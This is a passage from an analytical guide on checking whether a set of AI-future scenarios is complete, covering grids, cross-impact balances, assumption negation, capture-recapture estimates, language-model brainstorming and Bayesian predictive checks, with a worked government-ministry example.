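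### Filling the grid and recording the reasons

Morphological analysis, which GO-Science used to build its scenarios, can also test a finished set. The team marks the combinations that the set already covers and records why it left out each of the others. The ministry's result might look like this.

| Capability | Use by firms | Output | On the list? | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
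| Surges | Fast | Rises | Yes (A) | |
| Surges | Fast | Flat | No | Firms wouldn't pay for AI that didn't raise output |
| Surges | Slow | Rises | No | The growth would have nothing to do with AI |
| Surges | Slow | Flat | No | Firms use whatever is cheap |
| Stalls | Fast | Rises | No | Today's AI can't do enough |
| Stalls | Fast | Flat | No | Too dull to plan for |
| Stalls | Slow | Rises | No | The growth would have nothing to do with AI |
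| Stalls | Slow | Flat | Yes (B) | |

None of these reasons shows that a combination is impossible. "Firms use whatever is cheap" is the assumption that led to scenario C being missed, and writing it down lets someone ask for evidence. "Too dull to plan for" describes the readers' interest and has no bearing on whether the combination could happen. "The growth would have nothing to do with AI" may well be true, but that is a reason to keep the combination, because if cheap energy raised output while firms ignored AI, an analyst with only A and B on the list would attribute the growth to AI.

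For monitoring, the team should remove a combination only if its parts contradict each other. Each of the others should keep some probability, even if the team doesn't write a narrative for all of them.

A written record also lets outsiders find mistakes. For example, the Centre for Future Generations' record shows that it ruled out a pair in which AI can't automate AI research and nobody knows how to align very capable systems with their developers' goals. The team reasoned that alignment matters less when AI is less capable. But that pair described the world when the team finished its work in April 2025, so the rule as written removes the status quo. The published scenarios still include a plateau, and perhaps the team only meant that it would not vary alignment in that case.

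A grid can't reveal a factor that nobody included. It also quickly becomes unmanageable, which tempts teams to rule out pairs in bulk.

### Cross-impact balances

In cross-impact balances, experts judge pairs of outcomes instead of whole combinations. They rate how strongly each outcome of one factor promotes or hinders each outcome of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. For every combination, a program then adds up the ratings its outcomes give to each possible outcome of each factor. A combination is consistent if the outcome it contains for each factor has a total at least as high as that factor's other outcomes. Most applications have 10 to 20 factors, which can produce billions of combinations.

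A version with three factors is small enough to check by hand. Its ratings are invented, and a push away from one outcome counts as a push towards the opposite one.

| If this is the case | Push towards a capability surge | Push towards fast use by firms | Push towards settled liability rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability surges | – | +2 | −1 |
| Capability stalls | – | −2 | +1 |
| Firms use AI fast | +2 | – | +2 |
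| Firms use AI slowly | 0 | – | −2 |
| Liability rules are settled | 0 | +1 | – |
| Liability rules are unsettled | 0 | −3 | – |

One combination is capable AI, slow use and unsettled rules. Use gets +2 from capability and −3 from the rules, a total of −1, so it stays slow. The rules get −1 from capability and −2 from slow use, so they stay unsettled. Nothing pushes capability either way, so it can surge. The combination is therefore consistent, and the check finds this version of scenario C without anyone having to propose it. Only two of the other seven combinations are consistent: a boom with settled rules, and a stall with slow use and unsettled rules.

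Small changes in the experts' ratings can change the result. Suppose they had rated the effect of slow use on capability as −1 instead of 0, because weak sales leave developers with less money for computing. Scenario C would fail the test, while the boom and the stall would still pass. The team should rerun the program with each disputed rating changed, and keep any combination that passes in at least one version.

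In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) applied the method to a well-known set of climate scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000). The set was built around four main storylines about how the world might develop. Schweizer and Kriegler found that the storylines varied widely in consistency and that the set underrepresented futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

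Schweizer's earlier account, in *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, describes some highly carbon-intensive futures that were perfectly consistent and remained robust when Schweizer changed the underlying judgements. Their emissions might have exceeded the panel's range. The scenarios with the lowest emissions became much more consistent when Schweizer gave global environmental policy a stronger influence. Schweizer recommended making policy an explicit factor. GO-Science's scenarios do not include the British government's own policy as an explicit factor.

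This is good evidence that a prominent set written by experts can neglect a whole type of future, but weaker evidence that the method predicts well. Schweizer writes that the study anticipated observations that emissions were following the highest rates the panel had considered, but the observations cited date from 2006 to 2008, before the 2010 doctorate. A future can also be perfectly consistent and still be unlikely.

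The method favours futures that can last. Schweizer describes some of the less consistent scenarios as unstable or transitional, but a transition can easily continue past the target year. If slow use eventually leaves AI developers short of money, scenario C is unstable, yet it could still describe 2030. The method also works with pairs of factors, so it deals poorly with cases where a third factor changes how two others interact. In *Telling better stories*, Kemp-Benedict (2012) thought the method would be useful for the next climate scenarios, and more useful if combined with techniques that ensure diversity.

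### Negating the shared assumptions

A more direct way to find a future like C is to write down what all the listed scenarios assume and suppose that it is false. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) describe a method of this kind, which they developed at the research organisation RAND for a US Army exercise that looked up to 30 years ahead. They intended it for improving existing plans, but it also suits scenario sets.

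Planners first list the assumptions behind a plan, including unstated ones. An assumption is important if its failure would change the plan significantly. For each important assumption, the planners look for plausible events that could break it before the planning period ends. If they find any, the assumption is vulnerable, and they choose indicators for it, as well as actions that would help it hold or fail and actions that would prepare the organisation for its failure.

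Dewar and colleagues recommend working out those preparations by inventing a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed. Treating the failure as certain for an afternoon lets planners discuss what it would look like instead of arguing about whether it will happen.

#### Israel in 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, surprising both Israeli and American intelligence. Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had the long-range air power to strike deep inside Israel, an assumption it called the *konzepzia*, or concept. This made sense if Egypt aimed to reconquer the whole Sinai peninsula, which Israel had occupied since 1967.

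According to The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020), Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, realised that an all-out offensive could not regain Sinai, and chose a limited goal that his army could achieve. In the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), CIA historian Matthew Penney suggests that a war Egypt expected to lose could still make sense, because it might restore Arab prestige or force other countries to press for a better settlement.

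Negating the assumption gives "Egypt attacks without long-range air power". An analyst who took that as given would have to ask what Egypt could gain, and a short advance followed by negotiations is a fairly natural answer. Egypt's lack of long-range bombers was strong evidence against a war to reconquer Sinai but almost none against a limited war.

Other indicators were ambiguous for the same reason. Troops were massing near the Suez Canal and the Golan Heights, but they had held exercises there in earlier years, and Sadat had repeatedly threatened war without starting one. Spinder writes in *The Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War of 1973* that Israeli reservists at the canal could see Egyptian soldiers patrolling without helmets. This was consistent with either a real exercise or an army pretending to hold one.

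A missing scenario explains only part of the failure. American analysts had written in a May 1973 intelligence estimate that if Egypt went to war, it would do so "in spite of the military consequences". That was close to what happened, but Cohen and Davis (2012), in *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory*, write that the US government assumed until the attack that Israeli deterrence would hold. By 5 October, five of the six senior Israeli analysts covering Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the country's leaders didn't know that. A scenario has to reach the people who decide, and it has to be given enough probability for evidence to raise it.

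The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* defends the concept as a flexible working assumption of the kind every intelligence service needs, not a dogma. That is a fair defence of the analysts, who had to choose some interpretation. It is also a reason to negate assumptions routinely, since few people think to question an ordinary working assumption.

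#### Assumptions behind AI scenarios

The same exercise might give the ministry the following futures.

| Shared assumption | Negation | What the ministry might see |
|---|---|---|
| Firms use whatever AI can do cheaply | They don't | Record test scores and a flat economy |
| Developers sell their best models | They keep them for their own research | Scores of public models level off while private ones surge |
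| National statistics capture what AI produces | Much of it is free or unmeasured | Heavy use and better services, but flat measured output |

The ministry could easily mistake the future in the middle row for a stall, because it can test only the models it can obtain.

For quantities, the equivalent is to ask what could make a number very high or very low. Schweizer did this for American electricity demand in 2050. Widespread use of plug-in hybrid cars could add about 40 percent to a simple projection, while greater efficiency could avoid 40 percent of expected demand. The resulting range was much wider than the one in official forecasts, partly because those forecasts went only to 2030. The ministry could ask what would have to happen for people to use AI in 2 percent of working hours, or in 80 percent.

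Negating the listed assumptions can't expose one that nobody has noticed. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making. Outsiders may notice these more easily. Negation can also miss scenarios in which several assumptions fail together, because even ten assumptions form 45 pairs and few teams will explore them all.

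There is little evidence that the method works. An analyst in 1973 had dozens of assumptions to choose from, and only hindsight shows which one to negate. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. Even following one plan for years would not be enough without a competing plan to compare it with. They instead judge the method by whether planners find it useful, and report that Army planners did.

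### Scenario discovery

Scenario discovery works back from outcomes to scenarios, whereas most scenario teams write a story first and then work out its consequences. Analysts run a model with many combinations of inputs, pick out the runs with an outcome that matters to them, and use a program to find what those runs have in common, which becomes the scenario.

In the productivity model of Korinek and colleagues, for example, m is the share of tasks that AI affects, d is how widely it is used within those tasks, and a is the gain each time it is used. Their 2030 scenarios provide three values for each variable. Adding the 2026 level of d, 0.10, as a fourth value and running every combination gives 36 runs, and productivity rises by less than 1 percent in seven of them.

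| Possible explanation | Share of the seven low-productivity runs it covers | Share of its own runs with low productivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI affects few tasks (m = 0.2) | 4 of 7 | 4 of 12 |
| Use stays at its 2026 level (d = 0.10) | 6 of 7 | 6 of 9 |

Slow adoption explains flat productivity better than limited capability does, at least across these inputs. In three of the seven runs, AI affects more tasks than in the modest scenario, but its use has not spread since 2026. Analysts who had never thought of scenario C would find it in those three runs.

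But they would find it only because the inputs include a low value of d. If the search had started at 0.2, the lowest value in the published 2030 scenarios, the only low-productivity run left would have been the modest scenario itself. Scenario discovery can reveal surprising combinations within a model's ranges, but it can't reveal anything outside those ranges or anything the model leaves out. This model has no link from weak demand to slower AI progress, so no number of runs would produce a stall caused by poor sales.

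A related approach works with events instead of numbers. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that takes a list of possible events, with each event's requirements and effects, and finds every outcome that a limited number of events can reach. The program doesn't rank outcomes by probability, so familiar futures have no advantage over strange ones.

They tested the program on relations between six countries as of 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are in principle 32,768 possible combinations of pairs at war. With up to five events allowed, the program produced eight scenarios, and across them five different pairs went to war. The set included all three wars that broke out among these countries over the next five years. If each war was between a different pair, five pairs picked at random would have included all three only about once in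 45 tries.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers designed the test after the wars had happened. Although they used data from 2021, they were working in 2026 and already knew which events deserved a rule. A second test, on shipping routes, had a more mixed result. The scenario set for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

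### Independent teams and the overlap between their lists

Two teams can work separately and then compare lists. Besides finding more futures, this gives a rough idea of how many both have missed.

Ecologists use the same reasoning to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later see how many fish in a second catch carry marks. Suppose one team lists 12 futures, another lists 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found six of the first team's 12, so it seems to find about half of all futures. If its 10 are half of the total, there are 20:

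estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 16 futures, and by the capture-recapture estimate about four more are missing. The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are so small, and a rough 95 percent range for the total runs from the 16 already found to about 25. It also depends on what counts as the same future. If a stricter judge accepted only four of the six matches, the estimated total would rise from about 20 to 30.

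The calculation assumes that appearing on one team's list does not make a future more likely to appear on the other's. In practice, some futures are obvious and others obscure. Suppose there are 40 futures, and each team has a 90 percent chance of finding each of the 10 obvious ones and a 10 percent chance of finding each of the 30 obscure ones. Each team will list about 12, and about 8.4 will be on both lists, nearly all of them obvious. The estimate is then about 17 rather than 40. A future that neither team could think of has no effect on the estimate.

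Shared sources make this worse, because they give teams the same blind spots. In 1973, American analysts relied heavily on Israel's judgment of its own security position, so the agreement between the two countries' services was weaker evidence than it seemed. AI scenario teams read the same reports and sometimes share staff. Choosing teams with different backgrounds helps, but if one covers only economics and the other only security, their lists will barely overlap and the estimate may be too high.

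The estimate is therefore most useful as a warning. A small overlap suggests that the search is far from finished, while a large one may mean only that the teams think alike. The estimate also doesn't measure how important the missing futures are. Four missing futures could all be trivial, or they could include the one already under way.

### Language models as sources of alternatives

A language model can produce a hundred scenarios in minutes, which makes it appealing as an extra team. Researchers have tested how human its output looks and how varied it is, but these are easier to measure than whether the output adds a scenario the set is missing.

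*Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026) compared short scenarios from three OpenAI models with scenarios written by people. Experts could not tell the AI scenarios from the human ones. GPT-4, the most advanced of the three models, used the smallest variety of words. The version of GPT-3 that the researchers had trained on human scenarios produced broadly diverse scenarios that seemed the most human, but it took the most resources to set up. None of the models distinguished properly between time horizons, which is a serious fault when the question is whether something happens by 2030 or by 2050.

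These models are several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do. Word variety is also a crude measure, because two scenarios can share most of their vocabulary and describe opposite futures, or describe the same future in different words. But an expert's approval of a single scenario still gives no information about whether the set is complete.

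*Prompting for Policy* (2025) tested whether giving a model different personas would make its answers more varied. The researchers asked models for the kind of economic forecasts that the European Central Bank collects from professional forecasters, and compared the results with the human panel's. The models were about as accurate as the panel, including for 2024 and 2025, which their training data did not cover. But removing the personas made little difference, and the models' forecasts were very close together, while the human experts' varied much more.

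Close agreement on a roughly correct answer may be fine for a forecast, but it is a handicap when looking for missing scenarios, because 50 personas who agree amount to one opinion. The test covered only single-number forecasts, and asking for unlikely alternatives might have produced more variety. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, are also pessimistic about replacing a varied group of people with a model.

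Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that narratives from language models read smoothly but often don't stay consistent. This matters less when searching for missing alternatives than in a finished report, because people can repair a promising but flawed idea.

A team will probably get more from a model by giving it a narrow task than by asking for "ten possible futures". It could give the model the ministry's grid and ask for the most plausible story behind each combination that the ministry left out. It could also paste in all the scenarios, ask what they have in common, and then ask for a world in which each shared claim is false. The team should count distinct futures rather than pages of output, so 100 responses that contain only nine different futures count as nine candidates. Two models trained on much of the same text aren't independent, so an overlap estimate based on them would probably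 be too low.

A better test would give models scenario sets with a known omission and check whether the models supply the missing scenario. With old sets, a model's training data may already include how events turned out, which is the same problem as in the test of the six countries. Sets about questions that are still open would avoid this problem, but researchers would have to wait for the answers.

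### What the checks cost and when to stop

The efforts in this table are rough estimates for a small team with a finished scenario set.

| Check | Effort | Evidence that it finds missing futures |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | Hours | Logic guarantees a complete list, but not a useful one |
| Grid with reasons | Days | Produces many futures that teams judged plausible but did not publish |
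| Cross-impact balances | Months | Found a neglected type of future in a major climate set |
| Negated assumptions | Days | Planners' approval, and cases that are clear in hindsight |
| Scenario discovery | Days with an existing model, months without | A related program did well in a test designed after the events |
| Two independent teams | Twice the cost of one | The arithmetic is sound, but real teams are rarely independent |
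| Language models | Hours | Older models wrote convincing scenarios, but varied personas added little diversity |

It makes sense to start with the yes-or-no questions, because only they come with a guarantee. For a team with a few days, the best next step is to negate the shared assumptions, because an indicator chosen to separate the listed scenarios will never test what they all assume. The grid then catches combinations that the first two methods missed. Cross-impact balances take months, so they are worth doing for a set that many departments will use for years, but not for one that a single team will replace next spring.

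Each of these methods can produce futures indefinitely, so a team also needs a rule for stopping. A candidate deserves its own entry if leaving it out could lead to a wrong decision, either because it calls for a different decision, as scenario C does for cyber defence, or because its indicators would look like those of another scenario. Growth from cheap energy might need no action from the ministry, but it belongs on the list if analysts would otherwise mistake it for an AI boom. A labour ministry could use one entry for a boom led by a Chinese developer and one led by an American developer, but a defence ministry could not.

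The team can stop when two searches in a row, using different methods, turn up no candidate that passes this test. The methods should differ because a second brainstorm by the same people will mostly repeat the first. The team records everything it considered and left out in the catch-all, with the reason, so that nobody has to rediscover it.

A longer list does little harm to the calculation, because a scenario with a prior of 1 percent takes only 1 percent of the probability away from the others. The main drawback is that few officials will read 15 narratives. The ministry can therefore keep all 15 scenarios in the spreadsheet that updates the probabilities, each with its expected indicator readings, and write up only the four or five that matter most to its decisions.

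## How to notice during monitoring that no listed scenario fits

A team can check its scenario set thoroughly and still miss what actually happens. Its analysts then need to notice from the signpost readings that the set is incomplete, before anyone can say what is missing.

Posteriors show only which of the listed scenarios is most probable. The analysts also need to ask whether that scenario would have led them to expect what they have seen. The statistician George Box called these two tasks estimation and criticism in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). Estimation means assuming a model is true and working out what follows from the data, while criticism means checking whether the model could plausibly have produced such data.

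Box (1982) argues in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* that studying where the favoured scenario's predictions fail can probably reveal that a scenario is missing from the list, and may also give clues to what it is. Comparing the listed scenarios with each other can't reveal a missing one.

### How a predictive check works

In a predictive check, analysts first write down how probable each reading is under a scenario. When the readings arrive, they calculate how often that scenario would produce results at least as surprising as these. If that frequency is below a level they set in advance, they raise an alarm.

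In an example from Box, an investigator expects about 20 percent of trials to succeed, with as much confidence as 20 earlier trials would justify. Three successes in ten new trials would be unremarkable, because results at least that improbable occur 42 percent of the time. Eight successes would be alarming, because results at least that improbable occur only 0.13 percent of the time. Bayes' rule produces an estimate in both cases. After eight successes, it puts the success rate at about 40 percent, which matches neither the expected 20 percent nor the observed 80 percent, and the calculation does not flag the conflict.

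The check has to compare the readings with other possible results, because any exact set of readings is improbable. In the longer version of the ministry's example, four capability indicators appeared and ten economic ones did not. That exact result had a probability of 0.00017 under B, the stall, but even the most likely result under B has a probability of only 0.044.

A check doesn't require a rival scenario, so it is especially useful to a ministry that hasn't thought of scenario C. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) point out that physicists at the start of the twentieth century could tell that Newtonian physics had serious problems before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

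Requiring more indicators before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss C. If B is true, each capability indicator has a 0.2 probability of appearing, so all four appear 0.16 percent of the time and at least three appear 2.7 percent of the time. If C is true, all four appear 41 percent of the time and at least three appear 82 percent of the time. An alarm that requires all four would miss C more than half the time. A false alarm would mean a few meetings for the ministry, so it can probably tolerate an alarm that requires only three. But repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If analysts check two groups of fresh readings every quarter for four years, and each check has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is more than one in four.

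### Why the ministry should group its indicators

After the fourteen results, B has a posterior probability of 99.98 percent when compared only with A, the boom, but all four capability indicators contradict B. A check can miss this conflict, depending on how the analysts combine the readings.

The simplest check is to count misses, which are readings that went against what the scenario made likely. Each indicator has a 0.2 probability of missing under either scenario, so the analysts should expect about three misses in fourteen readings. The table gives the probability of at least as many misses as the ministry saw.

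| Check | Under A (both surge) | Under B (neither surges) |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 indicators | 10 misses: 0.00005 | 4 misses: 0.30 |
| 4 capability indicators | No misses: 1 | 4 misses: 0.0016 |
| 10 economic indicators | 10 misses: 0.0000001 | No misses: 1 |

B easily passes the overall check because its ten correct economic predictions outweigh its four wrong predictions, but it fails the capability check badly. A fails the economic check, so neither scenario fits, and the ministry can conclude this without having thought of C.

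Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, call an overall check of this kind a "portmanteau" check. They think it less useful than checks aimed at particular faults, because it doesn't show how the data and the model disagree. There is no general rule for choosing these more specific checks, but *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) recommends ones that are likely to fail if the model would give misleading answers to the most important questions. The ministry's spending on cyber defence depends on capability, so capability should have its own check.

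Indicators belong in the same group if the same mechanism would move them. Grouping them by region would not have helped. If each of two regions supplied two of the capability indicators and five of the economic ones, B would have two misses out of seven in each. That happens 42 percent of the time, so B would pass both checks. To group indicators well, analysts therefore need some idea of which parts of the world could move separately, though they don't need to know which way those parts will move.

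A group also needs enough indicators to be able to trigger an alarm at the 1 percent level. Two capability indicators are too few, because both would appear under B 4 percent of the time. With three, the chance that all of them appear under B falls to 0.8 percent, which is low enough.

#### Groups chosen after the readings arrive

Suppose an analyst looks through the fourteen results, notices four that went against B, and reports that four such misses have a probability of 0.0016. This figure is wrong because the analyst would have picked out any other four that missed. The probability that at least four of the fourteen miss is 0.30, as in the overall check.

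Box warns that people can find a pattern in almost any set of facts, citing the King of Hearts in *Alice in Wonderland*, who reads evidence of guilt into a nonsense poem. The ministry's grouping is convincing only if the analysts wrote it down before the readings came in. If they notice a new pattern later, they can make it a group and test it on the next readings.

#### Indicators that move together

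The figure of 0.0016 also assumes that the four capability tests are independent. If they all measure the same narrow skill, B's four forecasts would all miss together 20 percent of the time. Even a 10 percent chance of this raises the probability of four misses from 0.0016 to 0.021, which is too high to trigger an alarm at the 1 percent level.

A could pass every check because of the same problem. If all ten economic series come from the same national accounts, they count as a single miss, with a probability of 0.2. The check is working correctly in this case, because one flat set of accounts is weak evidence against a boom. The ministry needs economic indicators from other sources, such as company surveys and payroll records, before it can say that no scenario fits.

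### A monitoring routine

Analysts can do most of the preparation before the first reading. They write down the probability of each reading under each scenario, assign the indicators to groups, set the alarm levels and decide who has to respond to an alarm. They also keep indicators of assumptions that the scenarios share, such as how quickly employers use new capabilities, even though these can't distinguish between the listed scenarios.

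During monitoring, the analyst keeps a log of readings that were not expected under any scenario. An entry might record that several hospitals bought software for reading scans and hardly used it. The analyst should write the entry before deciding which scenario it supports, because people readily file an awkward observation under the nearest scenario. One odd reading means little, but five entries about unused software would justify a new group of indicators.

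Each scenario should also be compared with naive baselines, which are forecasts that require no theory. One baseline gives every indicator a 50 percent chance of appearing. Another gives each indicator an 80 percent chance of doing whatever it did last year. The table compares their results on the fourteen readings, assuming that last year, as this year, the capability indicators appeared and the economic ones did not. The score is a penalty in bits, so lower totals are better. For each reading, a forecast gets one bit if it gave the actual result a probability of one half, and two bits if it gave it a quarter.

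| Forecast | 4 capability readings | 10 economic readings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: both surge | 1.3 | 23.2 | 24.5 |
| B: neither surges | 9.3 | 3.2 | 12.5 |
| Coin toss | 4.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| Same as last year | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

B beats the coin toss overall but does much worse on capability, so the analysts should also compare scores within groups. A forecast of "same as last year" easily beats both scenarios. It explains nothing and will fail at the first turning point, but the analysts don't yet have much reason to trust a scenario that can't beat it.

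Finally, the form analysts use to report their conclusion needs a box for "none fits". When the leading scenario fails a check, analysts should not send the minister the posterior by itself, because it then describes a model "of questionable relevance", as Bailey and Box put it. Instead of "B, 99.98 percent", the ministry's analysts could more usefully write, "B explains the readings better than A, but B is wrong about capability and A is wrong about the economy. Neither should guide spending on cyber defence."

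### The appliedAI Institute's three projections

The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), a public monitor run by a German non-profit, weighs three projections of how fast AI will improve over 36 months. In August 2026 it gave 5 percent to a plateau, 50 percent to continued progress at the recent pace, and 45 percent to accelerated progress.

The monitor tracks 21 signals, grouped under four drivers: new AI designs, AI agents, the automation of AI research, and robotics. AI tools gather the news and draft a "current read" of each signal, which staff review. The appliedAI Institute then uses "structured judgment" instead of a formula to turn these reads into probabilities. It weights the drivers roughly equally, but considers the automation of AI research most likely to determine whether progress is continued or accelerated.

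The institute publishes its reasons, so readers can dispute them, and it describes the probabilities as a decision aid, not precise forecasts. Some projections also come with readings definite enough to fail. In a plateau, for example, scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 should stay below 50 percent, and the monitor already reports a score of 84.6 percent. But it doesn't give the probability of each reading under each projection. Nobody can therefore calculate how surprising a set of readings is, and the same reading can count in different ways:

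- The deployment of 50,000 humanoid robots a year is a sign of continued progress in the description of the robotics driver, but in the list of events that should prompt a new estimate it points to acceleration.
- Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, count towards both the agents driver and the research driver.
- The white paper excludes the construction of data centres from the drivers because it affects all three projections similarly, yet the monitor counts investment in them as a strong signal for the two faster ones.

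The monitor's three probabilities add up to 100 percent, which leaves none for the possibility that no projection fits. The appliedAI Institute calls the projections "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive" because one of them "will most closely describe what actually happens". By this standard, as with the expert panel's "best matching" scenario, the closest projection counts as correct, however badly it fits.

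Suppose AI software improves explosively while robots make no progress. Three drivers would point to acceleration and one to a plateau, and weighting them equally would pull the estimate towards continued progress, which describes neither the software nor the robots. Slow adoption would have a similar effect. The institute says that adoption doesn't define its projections, but it counts large-scale deployment by companies as a signal of acceleration. If AI capability surged and companies hardly used it, the low deployment would count against the acceleration projection, even though that projection described the capability correctly.

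The institute also lists eight kinds of event that would lead it to reconsider the probabilities. Five point to acceleration, two to a plateau, and the effect of the other, a geopolitical disruption, depends on the context. None would lead it to conclude that no projection fits. One of the eight is several laboratories reporting that AI writes most of their code. The white paper says leading firms had already reported this when the paper came out in March, so this event can't warn of anything new.

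Much of the monitor's process is sound. The institute promises a monthly scan, a quarterly review, and an extra review within two weeks of any listed event, and it asks readers which signals it is missing. It also lists conditions it expects to hold in all three projections, such as slow adoption of AI by organisations. Few scenario builders state their shared assumptions so clearly. The institute treats these conditions as fixed for the 36 months, but it could monitor them too.

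Adding a "none of these" option would change some of the institute's advice. The institute gives several measures, such as expanding Europe's computing capacity, a 95 percent chance of being needed because they suit both of its faster projections. If it assigned 10 percent to "none of these" and reduced the other probabilities in proportion, that figure would fall to about 86 percent. Many of its other proposals would stay the same, because it recommends them under every projection.

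### When an alarm calls for a better indicator

One objection to predictive checks is that every model fails some test. Gelman and Shalizi agree, writing that with enough data, any analyst could reject any model now used in the social sciences. Suppose indicators of one kind each have a 20 percent chance of appearing under B, and 24 percent of them appear. With 1,000 independent readings, a gap that large has a probability of only about one in a thousand under B, but it would hardly change any decision.

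No scenario is exactly true, so when an alarm sounds, the ministry should ask how far the scenario is from the readings and whether any decision depends on that gap. Gelman (2007), in *Comment*, describes checking as a way to explore how a model known to be wrong differs from the data. The objection also has less force for a ministry with only four readings than for a statistician with a huge dataset. With so few readings, a scenario has to be badly wrong to fail at the 1 percent level, and a bigger danger is that it will pass when it shouldn't.

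The readings may be misleading. Capability scores could rise sharply because developers trained their AI systems on the test questions, in which case B might still be right. The analysts can check this with a test whose questions are new. The appliedAI Institute tracks one such test, LiveCodeBench, which uses programming problems published after the AI systems' training data ends. If scores rise on old questions but not on new ones, the ministry needs better indicators. If they rise on both, the problem is more likely to be B.

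When the readings prove correct, the way a model fails can suggest what to change. Gelman and Shalizi describe a study of how redrawing electoral districts affects American state legislatures. The researchers began with a standard model, in which redrawing shifts the balance between the parties by a constant amount. A graph showed that the model didn't fit, although they had no alternative in mind. The pattern in the graph led them to a new model, in which the main effect of redrawing was to reduce bias, whichever party the bias had favored. Similarly, the ministry's four misses are all about capability and all in the same direction, which suggests a future with B's economy and much better AI.

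### Testing a newly added scenario

A scenario written after an alarm will fit the readings that caused it. Suppose an analyst repairs B by replacing its 20 percent chance for capability indicators with a rate estimated from the four readings. If all rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the repaired B gives four appearances out of four a probability of 56 percent, up from 0.16 percent. B now passes the check only because the analyst used the same readings to write and test it.

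Some statisticians object that certain predictive checks use the data twice. Gelman replied, as quoted in *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), that the model fits some aspects of the data almost automatically. A check on those aspects is unlikely to fail, so passing it is weak evidence for the model. The ministry should instead test the new scenario on readings that weren't used to write it.

The analysts therefore treat the new scenario like the old ones. Before next year's readings exist, they write down what the scenario leads them to expect that year and set an alarm level. At least one of those expectations should differ from what the other scenarios predict. The new scenario must also make some possible readings improbable, since a scenario compatible with everything would pass every check.

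For C, a good choice is how quickly employers start using new capabilities. Quick use of a new capability has a probability of 0.9 under A and B but only 0.2 under C. If three new capabilities become cheap next year and employers are slow to use all three, C will have passed a test that it could have failed, and A and B will have failed it, because that result had a probability of 0.51 under C and 0.001 under either of the others.

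If employers instead use all three quickly, C fails, because that result had a probability of only 0.008 under C. The economy would still be flat and AI would still be improving, so the ministry would need another explanation. The most natural one is that firms use AI without producing more.

The ministry may have to set its cyber defence budget before new readings arrive. It can still use C to stress-test the budget, because a stress test doesn't require C to be probable. But it has to wait for next year's readings before claiming that C is under way.
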